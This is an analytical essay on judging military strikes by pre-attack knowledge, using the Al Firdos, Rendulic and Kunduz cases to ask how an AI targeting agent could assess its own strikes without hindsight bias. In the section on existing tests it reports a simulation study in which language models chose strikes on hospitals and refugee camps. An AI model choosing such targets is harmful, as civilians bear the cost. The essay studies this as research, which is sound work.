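# Whether an AI agent can judge its own strikes by what it knew at the time

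## Judging a strike by what was known before it

Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker knew, expected and could have found out beforehand, regardless of the outcome. The bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War is a well-known example. Militaries are now beginning to use AI agents to help find and choose targets, so an agent may one day have to apply this standard to a strike it helped carry out, after learning the result.

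### The Al Firdos bunker

At about 4:30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, two US F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on a hardened building in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad. Planners had listed it as a command-and-control centre, a place from which Iraqi officers directed their forces. Hundreds of civilians were sleeping inside. Middle East Watch's *The Means and Methods of Attack*, part of a human rights investigation of the air war, cites Iraqi reports of 200 to 300 dead. West's *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (2020), a monograph for the US Army's staff college, puts the number at about 400.

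The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) describes the target as the planners saw it. Iraq had built it as an air-raid shelter and later converted it into a command centre. It was camouflaged and surrounded by barbed wire, with armed guards outside. US briefers added that they had intercepted military communications from the building and had seen military vehicles there in the preceding weeks. The coalition did not know that civilians, apparently officers' families, came in at night and slept on a level above the command centre. In a statement that day, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991), the White House called the bunker a well-documented military target and admitted that it did not know why civilians were there.

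The Department concluded from these facts that the bunker was a legitimate target, which coalition forces had no obligation to spare. It wrote that commanders have to decide on "the information reasonably available to them at the time" and should not be judged in hindsight. Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg.

The main objection came from Middle East Watch and concerns the days before the strike. On the day of the strike a US general, Richard Neal, told reporters that the building had been an air-raid shelter in 1985. Middle East Watch argued that anyone who knew this should have warned the population that the shelter was no longer safe, and should have checked whether people still slept there. One man who lost his wife and five children told the group that the family had started using the shelter two or three days into the bombing campaign,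 arriving at about five in the afternoon and leaving at about seven in the morning. Another general suggested that reconnaissance had missed the civilians because they went in after dark, but Middle East Watch pointed out that people leaving at seven would have walked out in daylight. The Pentagon never disclosed what checks it had made.

Middle East Watch and the Department of Defense used the same standard, under which the deaths alone did not make the attack unlawful and ignorance was not always an excuse. They disagreed about how much checking the planners had to do, and about a rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under that rule, an attacker must presume in case of doubt that a normally civilian building is civilian. The Department rejected the presumption as a novelty that puts the burden of proof on the side without the facts. Middle East Watch had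 already pointed out in 1991 that the US Air Force's own manual accepted it.

West, writing nearly thirty years later, takes a position between them. Given the intelligence the planners had, the strike was a valid attack on a military target, but a bunker in the middle of a neighbourhood called for closer scrutiny, and there is little sign that this one got it. West suspects that five weeks of very accurate bombing had made planners readier to accept a target without questioning it. The objection is therefore strong if it is that the United States never showed it had examined the target closely enough, and less certain if it is that no such examination took place. Only the intelligence file could settle that, and it was still secret when West wrote.

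### The rules that apply before an attack

Three rules of targeting law bear on a case like this, and each of them is about the attacker's position before the bombs fall.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building or bridge that serves both civilian and military purposes can count as a military objective. The Baghdad bridges, for example, carried the fibre-optic cables that linked Saddam Hussein to his southern forces.

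*Proportionality* limits attacks even on proper military objectives. The treaty forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are therefore judged as predictions. Expected civilian harm means the death, injury and damage foreseen before the attack, which can differ enormously from the harm that follows.

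*Precautions in attack* are the duties of care that apply before a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and refrain from or cancel an attack when the expected harm is excessive. In 1991, neither the United States nor Iraq was a party to the 1977 treaty, though the United States accepted many of its principles as customary law binding on everyone.

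Whether the Al Firdos strike was proportionate depended mostly on who planners reasonably expected to be inside. If they expected only military staff, they had little civilian harm to weigh beyond the risk to neighbouring houses. If they expected four hundred sleeping civilians, West doubts that destroying the command post could have been proportionate. The Department maintained that the law would not have required restraint even then, which is hard to reconcile with proportionality as Middle East Watch reads it, since civilians keep that protection inside a genuine military target. The bombs and the deaths are the same in both cases. A planner who expects no civilians only because they skipped an easy check can't use that belief as a defence, since the required precautions include a duty to verify. Lawyers combine these points in the reasonable-commander test, asking whether a reasonably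 well-informed commander, with the information reasonably available, could have decided on this attack.

### Four combinations of decision and result

Reasonable and unreasonable decisions can each turn out well or badly, because the result also depends on luck and on what the enemy kept secret.

| | Civilians unharmed | Many civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable decision** | Lawful | Lawful: Al Firdos, if the Department of Defense is right |
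| **Unreasonable decision** | Unlawful, and easily missed | Unlawful: Al Firdos, if Middle East Watch is right |

Lawfulness differs between the rows but not within them. A reviewer who judges by results will get two of the four boxes wrong, condemning the careful attacker who was unlucky and clearing the careless one who was lucky.

The careless strike with a lucky result is much easier to overlook. Suppose the planners in 1991 had made the same checks, but the families had happened to stay at home that night. If Middle East Watch is right about the duty to verify, the planners would still have breached it. But there would have been no bodies or television crews, and nobody would have asked a general about morning photographs.

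Suppose planners habitually skip an easy check before striking a kind of building where a family is sleeping three nights in ten. Seven of every ten such strikes will hurt no one. A military that investigates only when civilians die will never examine those seven, although its planners made the same mistake in all ten. Nor is anyone likely to correct the omission, since a commander whom a review wrongly clears has no reason to protest, unlike one whom it wrongly condemns.

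### What an AI agent is, and what it keeps

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, including plans, estimates and commands for other software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the scaffolding around it, which consists of memory, tools, and a control loop that calls the model repeatedly until the job is done. Such an agent might search an intelligence database, compare images, estimate how many people are in a building and pass a recommendation to an officer.

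In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which, according to Richard and colleagues, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) also reports that developers are now building, testing or selling language-model agents for battlefield management. An agent can therefore take part in a strike without releasing a weapon, by nominating the target or supplying the casualty estimate that a human relied on.

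Such an agent relies on three kinds of stored text to know later what part it played in a strike. Its *context* is the text available to the model at a given moment: instructions, incoming reports, search results and its own notes. Its *memory* is a store outside the context, such as a text file or database, that the agent can write to and read from in later sessions. *Logs* are the timestamped records that the surrounding software keeps of the model's inputs and outputs. The agent has no access to its logs unless someone places them in its context.

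A human planner remembers something of a decision, however unreliably, but an agent whose context has closed has only what its memory and logs preserve. Its memory also keeps changing. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that retains information is, a week after testing, no longer quite the system the testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change. Similarly, by the time an agent reviews a strike, its memory may hold the damage assessment and news reports alongside the notes it made beforehand.

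### The two tasks in judging one's own strike

To classify its own past strike, an agent has to recover the estimates on which it based its recommendation, and then judge whether those estimates and the decision that followed from them were reasonable.

What an agent expected before a strike is a question of fact, so its attempt to recover that expectation can be right or wrong. An agent in the planners' place might have put the chance of civilians being in the bunker at 2 per cent. After reading that hundreds died, it might say it had expected 20 per cent, because the news makes the danger look obvious. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias when people make it. If the agent then judged the strike using the 20 per cent figure, its legal reasoning would start from a false premise, even if every step were valid.

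Even if the agent correctly retrieves the 2 per cent figure, it may still call the strike reckless because so many people died, which is outcome bias. After a lucky strike, the errors of memory and judgement are reversed, so the agent may remember being more confident than it was, or approve a decision that it would have faulted had anyone been hurt.

Even if the agent correctly recalls and honestly reports that it expected no civilians, it still has to determine whether it should have expected them, given the building's history and a morning photograph it could have requested. To do that, it has to reconstruct the searches it did not run as well as the ones it did.

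### What existing tests measure

Researchers have begun to test how language models choose targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the closest work to the present question, put three models through 90 simulated international crises. In each, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted over 14 turns. Each turn they chose from 30 actions, of which 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps.

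Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes in each simulation and gave every such target a casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge scored 5 and a hospital 210. Of the three models, LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. The average casualty value of the protected sites they struck rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The rates are weak evidence of what a current system would do, because these models are well out of date and, as Drinkall acknowledges, a menu that is half strikes may have encouraged them to strike.

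The study's design matters more here than the rates. The researcher set a casualty value for each type of target, so the value is not the model's own forecast. It doesn't account for the time of day or warnings, two of the facts disputed in the Al Firdos case. Because the value is fixed, a strike cannot score better or worse than expected, so the design cannot represent a careless decision with a lucky result or a careful one with a terrible result. The agents wrote down private reasoning before acting, and Drinkall kept it for later study, but nobody asked the agents afterwards whether their strikes had been lawful.

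Other benchmarks are less directly relevant. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) scores 21 models for accuracy and refusal on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on military decisions, including whether they comply with humanitarian law. A good score on either would suggest that a model knows the relevant rules, but would not show that it can apply them to its own conduct after learning the outcome.

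No published experiment, including preprints from 2025 and 2026, appears to have had an AI agent classify its own past strikes as lawful or unlawful. Militaries may have run such tests in secret. A proper test would have an agent make targeting decisions under uncertainty, vary the results by chance while keeping the prior information the same, and then have the agent review its own decisions. So far, evidence on how language models make judgments when they already know the outcome comes mostly from forecasting, medicine, hiring and the choice of software tools.

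## The Rendulic acquittal and the rule drawn from it

The rule that the Department of Defense applied to the Al Firdos bunker comes from the trial of General Lothar Rendulic over the burning of houses in northern Norway. In February 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of unlawfully laying waste to the region. It held that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary against a Soviet attack, even though the attack never came. Lawyers still rely on the rule, but historians now doubt that Rendulic believed everything the court thought he did.

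### Finnmark and Troms, 1944–45

In 1944 Germany had an army in northern Finland, then its ally against the Soviet Union. On 3 September Finland made a separate peace and gave the German troops two weeks to leave. Rendulic, who had taken command of the 20th Mountain Army in June, could not meet that deadline. Two of his three corps were in central Finland and the third was on the Arctic coast, with 400 kilometres of impassable country between them. The southern corps had to cover about 1,000 kilometres of very poor roads to reach Norway. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, which roughly halved his strength. The tribunal described these difficulties in its judgment. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's official law report, *The Hostages Trial* (1949), reprints long extracts from it.

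Nobuo Hayashi and Carola Lingaas edited a book on the case, *Honest Errors?* (2024), and Hayashi summarises its findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). By his chronology, Soviet forces attacked Rendulic's troops in the far north on 7 October, entered Norway on 18 October and reached the border town of Kirkenes a week later. They then took up defensive positions near the Tana River, where the two armies fought for the last time in early November. On 28 October Hitler ordered Rendulic to devastate the counties of Finnmark and Troms, and the next day Rendulic told his units to destroy all houses and remove the inhabitants by force.

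Rendulic's troops burned villages and isolated homes, blew up bridges and roads, and wrecked ports and telephone lines, both inland and along the coast. The judges thought the destruction was as complete as an efficient army could make it, and the damage was still visible three years later. The destruction went on into the first weeks of 1945, but the Soviets never followed.

### The charge and the tribunal's reasoning

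Rendulic stood trial with other German generals in the Hostage case, so called because most of it concerned the shooting of hostages in the Balkans. The charge concerning Norway was based on Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 code of land warfare. It forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it.

The tribunal first held that an army must obey the law even if it loses a battle or a war by doing so, and that military necessity is an excuse only where a rule makes an exception for it. Article 23(g) contains such an exception, and the judges accepted that it might cover a retreating army that destroys property that would help its pursuers.

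There was evidence that the devastation had been unnecessary, and the judges conceded that, in retrospect, the facts could well support that conclusion. But they considered themselves "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They therefore left open whether urgent necessity had existed and asked only whether Rendulic had stayed within the limits of honest judgment.

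As the judges described it, Rendulic faced excellent Soviet troops with two or three land routes open to them and ships that could land men behind his lines. Cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he knew little of Soviet intentions. The judges also noted that German gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, and took them as signs that the army had expected an attack.

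The judges found that, given the conditions as Rendulic saw them, "he could honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the decision made". They held that he might have misjudged the situation but had committed no crime.

The acquittal covered only Norway. The tribunal convicted Rendulic on other counts, and the Jewish Virtual Library gives his sentence as 20 years. Among other things, the judges found that it was unlawful to execute Italian officers who had resisted a German demand to surrender at Split, in Croatia, and called the execution an act of vengeance.

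### "Honestly" or "reasonably"

The key sentence in the judgment uses the word "honestly", but writers on the case do not always quote it that way. Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute quotes the sentence twice, once with "reasonably conclude" and once with "honestly conclude". The law report has "honestly", as does a separate transcript reproduced in Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*. "Honestly" also fits the passage, since the judges had framed the question as one of "honest judgment" a few lines earlier.

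Tests of honesty and reasonableness can lead to opposite verdicts. A general might burn a valley because he is certain that tanks are coming, although an unread scouting report on his desk contains evidence that they aren't. His belief is sincere but unjustified, so he would pass a test of honesty and fail a test of reasonableness. Another general might privately expect no attack and burn the valley to please a superior, although the reports on his desk would have alarmed most officers. He would fail a test of honesty but pass a test based only on what a commander could reasonably have concluded.

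The Finnmark passage concerns more than sincerity. The tribunal wrote that Rendulic "could" honestly conclude that the destruction was necessary, but did not find that he actually reached that conclusion. It also called the conditions "sufficient", which implies some outside standard, but as Hayashi points out, it never explained what made them sufficient. It is also unclear whether the judges compared Rendulic with a reasonable commander.

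Elsewhere in the same judgment, the tribunal was much stricter about ignorance. It ruled, in a passage the United Nations War Crimes Commission also reprints, that generals in occupied territory must demand further reports when the ones they receive are inadequate. A general who fails to do so cannot use his own neglect as a defence. If the tribunal had applied that duty to Finnmark, it would have had to ask what Rendulic did to find out whether the Soviets were still coming. The modern reasonable-commander test combines both requirements, so a mistaken belief must be both sincere and reasonable on the information available.

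### What Rendulic believed in October 1944

*Honest Errors?* concludes from documents of the time that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region or the forced removal of everyone in it. Those ideas seem to have come from Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who governed occupied Norway. Terboven feared that the Norwegian government in exile would return to any territory the Germans gave up, so he wanted the north empty. On 26 October he declared that the Soviets would invade and that the area should be completely destroyed, and two days later Hitler approved his proposal. Rendulic and his senior officers wanted above all to get their army out, and regarded the devastation and forced removal as a distraction.

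Rendulic said some of this in court, according to the transcript published by Harvard Law School Library's Nuremberg Trials Project. Questioned by his own lawyer, he said he had agreed with the high command about the destruction but had not thought it absolutely necessary to move the population. Under cross-examination, he recalled telling Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, that the full evacuation was "not indispensable". He had wanted to gather the inhabitants into some of the houses and destroy the empty ones, but the high command refused.

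His chief of staff, Hermann Hoelter, gave similar evidence. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Hoelter agreed that the order of 28 October went far beyond what the army had planned at the beginning of the month, and that political reasons played a part. But he denied that this made the extra destruction unnecessary, saying "Not every military necessity has to be carried out." The staff had preferred the smaller plan partly out of consideration for Norwegians facing the winter.

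Hoelter's reply is coherent, because a general can think that a measure would protect his army and still decide to spare civilians from it. Rendulic also testified that once the second order arrived, he accepted that the high command had judged correctly. But Article 23(g) permits only destruction that war urgently requires. If Rendulic thought his army could escape while leaving enough houses standing to shelter the population, then burning those houses as well was at most useful. This objection applies to the part of the devastation that came from Terboven's plan, but not to the roads, bridges and empty buildings that Rendulic had meant to destroy anyway.

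Hayashi therefore concludes that Rendulic's plea was most likely an after-the-fact rationalisation of Terboven's political project. But a proclamation to the Norwegian population in autumn 1944, which the prosecution read out and the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces, had already called the evacuation a military necessity. Rendulic's name was on it beside Terboven's, but he testified that Terboven had drafted the text and that his own staff had agreed to it by telephone. The proclamation proves that the Germans gave this reason at the time, and not only at Nuremberg, but it leaves open whether the reason was Rendulic's own.

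Rendulic also made a more damaging statement in May 1947, two months before the trial opened. He told Norwegian interrogators that the destruction had not appeared necessary and that the Germans could have avoided part of it. The prosecutors never submitted the interview report to the tribunal. This too was a later account, given by a prisoner who knew that the Soviets had not come, so it can't settle what he thought in 1944. But if the judges had compared it with his testimony, they would have seen that his recollection was not stable.

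### How the court handled his account

In his closing speech, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), Rendulic's lawyer told the judges that the defence had relied especially on Rendulic's own testimony, and that his trustworthiness should therefore weigh heavily. He also asked them to judge necessity by the conditions of the time and never by later events. He argued that the Soviets' failure to advance proved little anyway, because nobody could tell whether the destruction itself had deterred them.

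According to Hayashi, the judges accepted Rendulic's description of the military situation without working out what he knew, or could have known, about each part of the region at each date. Yet Rendulic himself testified that from about the end of November he no longer expected the Soviets to pursue him overland through Finnmark, though he still thought they might land from the sea. Fear of a land pursuit can therefore explain an order given in October, but not the burning of houses in January.

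The same tribunal had been far more suspicious of the defendants' accounts on the Balkan charges. The general part of its judgment, also in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, treats captured German orders, reports and war diaries as close to an admission wherever they count against a defendant. The judges warned that even the most credulous court could believe only so much of the generals' attempts to explain such records away. In the Finnmark passage, they did not compare Rendulic's account with any of his orders, plans or diaries. The only physical evidence they cited was the gun emplacements, which suggest that his army expected an attack but not that he thought the army had to burn every house.

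The prosecution was partly to blame. Norway had collected far more evidence than the American prosecutors used. Emily Crawford, another contributor to *Honest Errors?*, notes that the prosecutors also left serious inconsistencies between key witnesses unchallenged. In cross-examination, a prosecutor pressed Hoelter on Terboven's politics and on why the destruction went on for so long. But the closing speech in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript made little of this and attributed the devastation mainly to Rendulic's own Nazi convictions.

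The speech was also wrong about the dates. The prosecution claimed that the main Soviet force had halted around 21 October, and that none of Rendulic's men had seen a Russian for more than a week when the order came. But the Red Army did not reach Kirkenes until 25 October, and in testimony published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, a Norwegian general put the last contact between patrols at 6 November. Rendulic's fear of pursuit was quite plausible when he signed the order, and the prosecutors weakened a good case by denying this.

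The strongest military witness against Rendulic's order was Ferdinand Jodl, one of his own corps commanders. Jodl testified that the order was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign his commission before carrying it out again. But he said this after the war, when everyone knew that no invasion had followed, and the tribunal had ruled out judging the order by hindsight. A divisional commander's letter of 29 October 1944 objecting to compulsory evacuation was better evidence in one respect, because he wrote it before anyone knew the result. But he was worried about the army's reputation and about sabotage, and Rendulic testified that the letter had never reached him.

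In the judges' defence, this was a criminal trial, so they had to presume Rendulic innocent and acquit him unless the prosecution proved his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They could acquit him without believing him, so the Hostage case is poor evidence of what he actually thought.

### A rule without a source

The judgment's legal basis was as weak as its factual basis. Sean Watts, who wrote about the rule's origin for *Honest Errors?*, found that the judges cited almost no authority for it. An international court would normally show that a rule comes from a treaty, the settled practice of states or general principles of law. The tribunal referred loosely to customs and practices that civilised nations accept and warned against making international law too rigid, but it did not say where the ban on second-guessing commanders came from.

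States adopted the rule anyway. Watts considers it well settled today, since modern treaties on the conduct of war often implicitly allow for honest mistakes, and national laws and military manuals require reviewers to use only the information available at the time. The rule's authority now comes from that later practice, so doubts about Rendulic's honesty do not undermine it. Hayashi thinks the rule would have emerged from another case if the tribunal had convicted Rendulic. The judges could also have stated the same rule and still found that his supposed error was not honest.

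### Rendulic as a witness to his own beliefs

A rule that judges people by what they believed at the time is only as reliable as the evidence of those beliefs. In the Finnmark case, the main evidence was Rendulic's own testimony three years later, when he knew the outcome and had a strong reason to present himself as a worried commander. The court could have compared his testimony with better evidence, the army's plan from early October, and asked what had changed by the end of the month apart from Hitler's order.

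The order that Rendulic issued on 29 October is the document closest to the decision, but it would have been of limited help in showing how the army judged the threat. He explained in court that German regulations required the first paragraph of an order to describe the enemy's position. In this one, he said, "there was no enemy", so he had copied Hitler's text into that paragraph. He may have meant only that an evacuation order is not a battle order. Either way, the order gave Hitler's reasons in place of the army's usual estimate of the threat.

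Rendulic's account can't simply be corrected for bias, because the likely biases have opposite effects. Knowing that the Soviets never came would tend to make the danger look smaller in memory, while his interest in an acquittal would make it look larger. Hayashi also considers the reverse case, in which the Soviets did advance. The burnt houses would have slowed them down, few people would have asked whether Rendulic had burned them for that purpose, and the same untested belief would have been taken for foresight.

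Anyone who reviews their own decision is in a weaker position than the tribunal was, because they are both witness and judge, and there is no prosecutor to produce the earlier plan. The same is true of an AI agent, so its later explanation of a strike needs to be checked against an estimate it recorded beforehand. That estimate also has to be separate from the justification the agent gave its superiors, because a record made at the time, such as Rendulic's proclamation, may not reveal what its author thought.

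## What the reasonable-commander test asks

The tribunal that tried Rendulic asked only whether he could honestly have thought the destruction in northern Norway was necessary. Lawyers today ask five questions about an attack: what the attacker believed, whether the belief was honest, what information was reasonably available, whether the attacker made the feasible checks, and whether the expected civilian harm was excessive in relation to the military advantage. A German colonel's decision to bomb two fuel tankers in Afghanistan in 2009 is a good case for working through these questions, because investigators reconstructed that night almost minute by minute and lawyers still disagree about whether he did enough.

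### The fuel tankers at Kunduz

On the afternoon of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two tankers carrying fuel for a supplier of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. They killed one driver and made the other drive. At around 6:15 p.m. the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The Taliban phoned other fighters for help and went to a village mosque to demand more help, and villagers arrived with fuel cans.

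Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, heard of the hijacking at about 8:30 p.m. Intelligence that summer had warned of a vehicle-bomb attack on the base, and he feared the Taliban would use the tankers for one. A US bomber found them at about 12:15 a.m. and sent back video for half an hour, until it ran low on fuel. NATO headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein had no troops there, but he declared contact on the grounds that the threat was imminent. Two US F-15E fighters arrived at 1:08. Klein gave the order at about 1:40, and at 1:49 the fighters dropped two 500-pound bombs.

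Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Germany's federal prosecutor put the dead and wounded together at about 50, most of them Taliban. The Business Standard's *European human rights court backs Germany over Kunduz airstrike case* reports that the Afghan government counted 99 dead, including 30 civilians, and that independent rights groups estimated that 60 to 70 civilians had died.

### The texts behind the test

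The rules on proportionality and precautions are in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I. Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol covers wars between states, which the Afghan conflict of 2009 was not. Marchant argues in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz* that customary law still required the same precautions there.

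Several states added declarations about which information to use when judging a commander's decisions. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, sees the Rendulic judgment's influence in them. Germany declared that reviewers must judge a decision on the basis of the information available to the decision-maker "at the relevant time, and not on the basis of hindsight". The United Kingdom's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders at the relevant time. The British wording more clearly includes facts that a commander did not have but could easily have obtained.

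The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, also requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available at the time. The revision tells them to presume that people and objects are protected unless that information indicates they are military objectives. The Department had rejected a similar presumption after the Gulf War.

The test's best-known wording comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For direct attacks on civilians, according to Nasu in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), the tribunal instead required proof that a reasonable person could not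 have believed the victims to be combatants.

These formulas give different results in borderline cases. Suppose that, on the same evidence, half of all competent commanders would have foreseen excessive casualties and half would not. A reasonable person "could" have expected them, so the attack fails on the Galić wording. But a reasonable commander could also have gone ahead, so the attack passes a test worded that way. A reviewer, human or machine, therefore has to know which version it is applying before classifying a close case.

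### What Klein believed

Klein said he was sure that everyone on the sandbank was Taliban. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, insurgents often used the river crossing, and the nearest village was 850 metres away. An informant, speaking through an interpreter, reported that only insurgents were present. Klein had his intelligence officer repeat the question at least seven times, and the informant gave the same answer each time.

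The prosecutor's office found this account credible, and it has better support than Rendulic's had. The three men who were with Klein in the operations room said they had believed the same thing. Staff reports from that night mention no civilians. About four hours before the strike, Klein had also refused to bomb a disabled German truck because a house stood 65 metres from it, which an officer indifferent to civilian lives would probably not have done.

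The seven calls are only weak evidence that Klein doubted the informant, though some critics read them that way. An officer who trusted his source might still keep asking in case new people had arrived. The cockpit transcript is harder to reconcile with Klein's statement that he had assumed both drivers were dead or gone. When the pilots asked about the people on the ground, the base replied, in words that Marchant quotes, "if the driver's still alive down there he's willing to sacrifice that." Someone in the operations room had evidently considered that one civilian might be there. The remark does not show that anyone suspected a crowd of villagers, so Klein probably passes the test of honesty on the point that mattered most.

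### What he could have found out

An honest belief does not excuse a breach if a feasible check would have corrected the belief. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. Marchant cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's list of relevant factors: how long the extra information would take to get, how much uncertainty it would resolve, what else the surveillance aircraft had to do, and how much danger the aircraft would face.

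Piątkowski describes a clear failure from long before the treaty. On 1 September 1939, the German air force sent two reconnaissance aircraft to look at the Polish town of Wieluń, minutes before its dive bombers were due to take off. Fog hid the town, and the bombers left without the result. Piątkowski concludes that the Germans bombed Wieluń deliberately. Even if they had sincerely expected to find Polish troops there, they would fail the modern test because they did not wait for a check that was already under way.

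Klein did wait for his checks. The informant described the stranded tankers, the vehicles trying to free them and the people moving about, and the video showed the same things. This reassured Klein and later the prosecutor. However, the video could confirm only what was visible from the air. The Taliban dressed like the villagers, and although the bomber's crew saw rifles and grenade launchers, they couldn't tell whether everyone was armed. Klein therefore had only the informant's word on whether civilians were present. Marchant also reports a claim that the interpreter had said only that the people were "all involved", which would have been equally true of villagers filling cans.

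A secret NATO report, leaked to *Der Spiegel*, criticised Klein for relying on a single human source. Marchant replies that the law does not require a second one, and suspects that NATO was applying its own procedures, which can be stricter. She still thinks he had a duty to ask for more help. Shortly before they reached the river, the F-15s had met an A-10, a slower type of attack aircraft that NATO had used to inspect a doubtful target in 1999. Klein had also never requested a surveillance aircraft, though the crew of one offered its services soon after the bombs fell.

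Marchant says Klein had seven hours to do so, but that counts from when the tankers got stuck. Klein had known of the hijacking for about five hours, and the first aircraft had found the tankers only an hour and a half before the strike. He also had reasons not to wait. The combat troops he could send at once were too weak for a ground attack, he expected to lose the fighters at any moment, and if the Taliban freed the tankers, they would drive them through villages where an attack would endanger more people. The prosecutor accepted these reasons. Marchant concedes that another aircraft might not have been available, so the fair criticism is that Klein failed to ask for one.

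Klein's refusal of a low pass over the sandbank is harder to defend, because it needed no other aircraft. The pilots repeatedly asked to make one. It would have warned the people below and given them a chance to run. Klein said they must have heard aircraft for hours without leaving, and that low passes had failed to scare off insurgents before. But in the transcript, the base tells the pilots to "hide", which is hard to reconcile with his certainty that everyone had already heard them. A low pass might have let the Taliban leaders escape, but the tankers, which he described as his main target, could not have moved.

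On these facts, a reasonable commander could have believed the informant, but should probably have accepted the pilots' suggestion before acting. Marchant reports, citing a human rights group that supported the victims, that the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded the attack was unlawful. The committee's report is not public, so outsiders can't tell which failure led to that conclusion.

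### Excessive harm without a number

Klein predicted no civilian deaths, so the prosecutor saw nothing to weigh against the advantage of destroying the tankers. But if a feasible check would have revealed villagers, the comparison has to include the number it would have revealed. Marchant thinks the expected death of one driver would probably have been proportionate. With dozens of villagers, much would depend on how soon the Taliban could have freed and used the tankers.

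The treaty, the declarations, the US manual and the tribunal's judgments set no permissible ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage and no minimum probability that a target is military. National manuals also differ on how much doubt should stop an attack. Nasu cites a British manual under which people get the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and a Norwegian manual under which commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

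The law also doesn't specify how to combine probability with scale. If a planner sees a 2 per cent chance that 400 civilians are inside a bunker, the probability-weighted average is 0.02 × 400 = 8 deaths. But the planner thinks that there are probably no civilians inside, with a small chance that a strike would kill 400. The phrase "may be expected" leaves open whether to weigh the eight deaths or the small risk of four hundred. Even if an AI agent recorded the 2 per cent exactly, its reviewer would still need human judgement, or a policy that humans had chosen, to decide whether the risk was excessive.

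### The moment of judgment

The rule against hindsight excludes information that arrives after the last chance to stop the attack, which comes later than the order. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack lasts until then. At Kunduz, nine minutes passed between the order and the explosions. If the informant had rung at 1:45 to report children at the tankers, Klein would have had to call the fighters off, and a review that stopped at 1:40 would have missed any failure to do so. The last chance to stop an ordinary guided bomb is usually at its release, but an operator may be able to divert some missiles in flight.

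NATO pilots acted on this duty during the Kosovo war. On 14 April 1999, they began to doubt that a convoy they were attacking near Djakovica was military. Commanders suspended the attack, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled further strikes when its crew reported civilian vehicles. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that neither the aircrews nor their commanders had been reckless enough to justify charges.

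The German prosecutor took a narrower view of the duty, reasoning that once Klein had concluded that no civilians were present, he no longer had to choose his means and methods to spare them. Marchant considers this a serious legal error, because the duty of care lasts throughout the attack. This reasoning probably did not change the result, since she found no sign that Klein learned of civilians before the bombs fell, and he had in any case rejected 2,000-pound bombs and asked for delayed fuses to limit the blast.

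Anyone else who can stop an attack shares the duty. One of the F-15 pilots told the other that something didn't feel right. They raised their doubts with the German air controller, who told them the threat was imminent, and they assumed he knew more than they did. Marchant thinks this was enough to meet the duty. When several people and programs handle one strike, a reviewer therefore needs a separate cut-off and account of the available information for each.

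### A breach of the law and a war crime

A state can breach the law of war because its forces neglected a feasible precaution. To convict a person of a war crime, a court must also find a guilty mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. For the crime of disproportionate attack, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) requires that the attacker launched the attack intentionally, knowing that it would cause *clearly* excessive civilian harm. A careless commander who sincerely expects no civilians can therefore break the law without committing this crime.

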